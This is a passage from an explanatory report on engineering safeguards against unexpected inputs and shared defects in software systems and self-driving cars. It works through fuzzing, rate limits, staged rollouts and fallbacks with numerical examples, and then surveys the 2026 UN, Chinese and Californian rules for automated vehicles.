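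A proof covers only what someone has modelled and specified. Proving that Service Control could never follow a reference to missing data would have prevented Google's crash in June 2025. But Qantas flight 72 would still have dived even if engineers had proved that Airbus's filter met its written requirements. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so proofs are more practical for the hand-written limits around a learned system than for the learned system itself.

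### Handling unexpected input

The cheapest safeguard is to check each value before using it. This would have caught the blank fields at Google and the oversized list at Cloudflare. In both cases, and at CrowdStrike, the bad data came from the company itself, so engineers should check internal data as strictly as external data.

A program needs a sensible way to continue after it rejects an input. It can set the item aside for staff, as the original British air traffic software would have done, and carry on with other work. But staff then have to deal with those items, and a strict check can also reject good data.

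Programmers can also generate odd inputs automatically, a technique known as fuzzing. A testing tool alters valid inputs at random, feeds them to the software and checks for crashes. Better versions keep the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further.

Suppose a failure requires four independent conditions, each true of one flight plan in 100. All four then occur together in one plan in 100 million. A system that handles 750 plans an hour would encounter such a plan about once every 15 years. A test machine that runs 1,000 plans a second would reach one in about 28 hours.

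Fuzzing is best at finding crashes, because a computer can recognise them without help. It can find wrong answers only if someone supplies a rule to check them against, for example that a flight must enter British airspace before leaving it. The testing program also has to vary the right part of the input. CrowdStrike's test cases never varied the field that later caused the crash, so running them more times would not have revealed the fault.

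A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a system as it runs. One kind keeps a car within its operating domain by comparing the weather, light, speed and type of road with the approved limits. When the car nears a limit, the monitor can slow it down, make it pull off the road or prevent it from starting a trip.

Such a monitor can enforce only limits that someone has set and the car can measure. The car can detect rain fairly easily, but the depth of water on a road is much harder to judge. The monitor also has to act early. At 65 mph, a car needs almost three minutes to reach an exit three miles away, so waiting until heavy rain begins may be too late. A larger safety margin solves this but keeps cars off the road on days when they could have driven safely.

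Restricting where a system operates clearly works when the company knows where the danger is. After Waymo stopped using freeways, its cars could not enter freeway construction zones, but the company also lost every trip that needed a freeway. There is much less evidence that automatic monitors recognise unfamiliar dangers in time, and the results for Bansal and colleagues' obstacle checker come only from simulation.

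### Slowing or stopping a runaway process

A common rate limit gives a program an allowance of B actions, which refills at r actions a second. However badly the program behaves, it can perform at most this many actions in t seconds:

B + rt

Suppose a fault makes an airline's refund program issue 20 refunds of $50 each every second. The table compares a rate limit that allows 100 refunds at once and then one a second with the same limit plus a daily spending cap.

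| Safeguard | Refunds in the first hour | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,000 | $3.6 million |
| Rate limit | 3,700 | $185,000 |
| Rate limit and a cap of $20,000 a day | 400 | $20,000 |

The rate limit only slows the loss, while the cap stops it after about five minutes. But if a storm cancels hundreds of flights, the cap will also stop refunds customers are owed. Someone has to be available to raise it, and if staff have to raise it every week, they may stop checking why. A company also has to make the program obey the cap, which Knight Capital did not do with its position limit.

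Spacing out retries keeps machines from overloading a server. Suppose 10,000 machines lose their connection to a server that can accept 500 connections a second. If they all try again after exactly one second, most will fail and then retry together. If each waits a random time of up to a minute, about 167 will try each second and the server can accept them all, but the average wait rises to 30 seconds.

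Random waiting spreads retries out but does not limit how many there are, so during a long overload engineers may also need a retry budget. In the earlier example of a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, one retry for every request cut the safe load to 500. If retries can make up no more than 10% of the original requests, the formula of Huang and colleagues gives:

1,000 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 909 requests a second

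The server would then recover at its normal load of 700. Some requests that would have succeeded on a second attempt now fail, but this is better than a collapse in which nearly all requests fail.

An automatic cut-off, or circuit breaker, halts activity when a count, price or error rate passes a limit. Trading halts are the best-known kind. A runaway process is often so far outside the normal range that a limit can catch it quickly with few false alarms. For example, a fault might cause a program that averages 1,000 actions an hour, with a standard deviation of 100, to perform 100,000.

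| Hourly limit | False alarms, if normal activity follows a bell curve | Time to stop the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | About 12 a year | 47 seconds |
| 1,500 | About one in 400 years | 54 seconds |

Allowing seven extra seconds removes nearly all the false alarms if activity follows a bell curve. Real activity has more extreme peaks, so it would exceed the second limit more often. Those peaks tend to come during a crisis, when people most need the service. A cut-off is also little use against a single harmful act, such as driving into a pedestrian, because it triggers only after a count has built up.

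### Containing a shared defect

In a *staged rollout*, a company sends a change to a few machines first and waits to see how they behave. Suppose it has 10,000 machines and sends an update to 1% of them for one day. The update has a defect that causes a failure once in 1,000 machine-days on average. The first stage provides 100 machine-days, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − e^(−100 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 10%

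Nine times in ten, the company would see nothing wrong and release the update to every machine. It would then have about ten failures a day. A larger or longer first stage gives a better chance:

| Machines in the first stage | Length | Chance of seeing the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 10% |
| 100 | 7 days | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 95% |
| 100 | 30 days | 95% |

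These figures assume that engineers recognise failures caused by the defect. If machines also fail for ordinary reasons once in 100 machine-days, the last two rows would include about 30 ordinary failures and three from the defect. Three extra failures are well within normal variation, so a simple count would not reveal the defect. Engineers would need to investigate each failure or find a feature that the three share.

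A staged rollout works best against defects that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers so soon after it arrived that even a very small first stage would probably have exposed it. A staged rollout does not catch a defect that needs a later trigger, as Google found when its new code reached every region without running. Changes to data and settings therefore need their own staged rollouts. The first stage should also cover varied conditions, because a trial of a hundred cars in Phoenix would not test how they drive in snow.

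If a defect gets through, the quickest remedy is often to return to the previous version. This requires each machine to keep a usable copy and, ideally, to switch back automatically after several failed starts. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) requires a vehicle to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted, but this does not help when a defective update installs correctly.

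Reversal has other limits. At Knight it made the problem worse, because the danger was in the old code. The previous version may also lack an important fix, as the older Airbus software apparently did. Reversal also only prevents further harm, so it helps less when the first failure can kill someone.

An independent fallback can act before anyone has diagnosed the defect. It is usually a simpler system with one job, such as braking for an obstacle, so it is easier to check than a second complete driving system. The strongest example is Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash. In most of Volvo's simulations, it avoided the pedestrian. A fallback adds equipment and false alarms, and it sometimes interferes with the main system. Like design diversity, it reduces the chance of a shared failure but doesn't eliminate it, because both systems may depend on the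 same sensor or power supply.

### When one safeguard gets in the way of another

Staging a release delays urgent fixes. Suppose the defect in the last example is already on all 10,000 machines, causing ten failures a day, and the company has a fix. If it sends the fix to 1,000 machines and waits three days, the other 9,000 will have about 27 failures in the meantime. Suppose also that a bad fix would cause 1,000 failures if every machine received it at once, but only 100 if the company caught it in the first stage. Staging is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bad fix is greater than:

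27 ÷ (1,000 − 100) = 3%

Rolling out a fix quickly matters more when it closes a security flaw, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack machines that do not have it yet.

One solution is to stop the dangerous activity everywhere at once and release the permanent fix in stages. Waymo took the first of these steps after the San Antonio flood. The company loses business while the restriction lasts, but an overly cautious restriction is usually less harmful than a bad fix. This approach does not work for pacemakers or airliners in flight, which cannot suspend operation.

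A second conflict is that the safe state, stopping, usually protects a car's passengers but can endanger other people. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin and blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). There is no public evidence that the delay changed what happened to any of the victims.

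The problem extends beyond one company or city. Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes a July 2026 letter from the head of NHTSA to robotaxi companies, which reported that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and smoke. The agency's head also wrote that such scenes are not rare, so makers cannot reasonably treat them as unexpected inputs.

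Programming cars to move out of the way can also cause harm. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman because it followed a rule to pull over after a collision. Ideally, a car needs options such as leaving the road, pulling to the side or stopping where it is, and enough information to choose between them. A car whose sensors or software have failed may lack that information, so emergency workers also need a way to move it themselves.

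A cut-off is software too, and a company usually copies it to every machine. If a false reading reaches every machine, they can all shut down together, much as Britain's main and backup air traffic systems did.

Limiting how many machines an automatic cut-off can shut down at once can prevent the remaining ones from being overloaded. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60% of capacity. If the cut-off removes 30, the other 70 run at about 86%. If it removes more than 40, the rest are overloaded. The company could therefore let the cut-off remove up to 30 servers and require a person to approve any more.

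The same limit would be wrong for cars facing a real danger that affects all of them. If every road in a city is icy, no car should keep driving just because 30% of the fleet has already stopped. It makes more sense for cars to refuse new trips and slow down before stopping. Companies also need to plan where a whole fleet can wait.

### What the rules for automated vehicles require

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because it works under two international agreements. One text is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to incorporate it into its own law (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The United States will almost certainly not incorporate it, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone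 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft.

The other is a UN Regulation for approving vehicles. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore could not take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to come into force in about a month.

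Both texts depend on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The maker must also run a safety management system that auditors check.

| Question | What the maker must do | What the maker largely decides |
|---|---|---|
| How safe is safe enough? | Match a competent and careful human driver | How to define and apply that standard |
| How much testing is enough? | Use simulation, track tests and real roads, and show that the simulator is credible | The mix and amount, though authorities can demand more |
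| Where may the car drive? | Describe its operating domain | The limits of that domain |
| What happens after release? | Monitor the cars, record safety data and report serious events | How to find and investigate problems |

According to Sidley, the global regulation sets no numerical performance requirements and requires no particular technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the UN sessions, notes that both texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makers would be asked to explain how they apply the human-driver standard, with no one method presumed to be better.

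That guidance also refers to national standards on functional safety, which covers dangers from parts or programs that malfunction, and on safety of the intended functionality, which covers systems that work as designed but cannot handle the situation. The second is more relevant to unexpected inputs.

Supporters of safety cases can point out that makers can train a system to pass a fixed test without making it much safer in other situations. A safety case can also cover a new kind of danger before regulators write a test for it. But the maker writes the safety case, and a company can overlook gaps in its own controls, as Knight did. Audits should make this less likely if the auditors understand the system well enough to see what is missing. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather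 than definitive proof that the technology is safe.

Reporting and monitoring are the requirements most likely to help against shared defects, because the maker can learn from the first failure that every other car may be at risk. Neither UN News nor Sidley mentions a limit on how many cars may receive an update at once, or how many may stop together. The treatment of safe states is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14 (UNR text)* (2026) records that experts wanted to drop a passage from the guidance because they had not fully explored how different kinds of vehicle would reach a lower-risk condition.

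China has made more detailed rules. Its mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car relies on a person as its backup and that person doesn't respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. This should leave fewer cars stopped in the middle of traffic, but changing lanes is dangerous if the car's sensors have failed.

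The United States has no comparable federal regulation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA relies mainly on recalls, investigations and an order, revised in June 2025, requiring companies to report certain crashes. States have added their own rules. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

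The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced more detailed rules for autonomous vehicles, approved on 28 April 2026. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, a permit requires a safety case and, in each phase, 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur less than once every 17,000 miles or so on average. The mileage requirement can catch a car that is clearly not ready, but most of the evidence about rare failures has to come from elsewhere.

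To keep cars from blocking emergency workers, the state also requires companies to answer the workers' calls within 30 seconds and provide a manual override for moving a stopped car, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. When local officials declare an area closed, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and avoid it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. For serious incidents, companies may have only 24 hours to send the state details, instead of the usual 72, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

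These rules closely address the problems seen during the San Francisco power cut. They should work well for a single fire or shooting. In another citywide emergency, though, a company would have to answer dozens of calls at once, and an order to leave an area might not reach cars that had lost their mobile connection. The 30-second rule therefore requires companies to have enough staff for such an emergency, but leaves them to work out the number.
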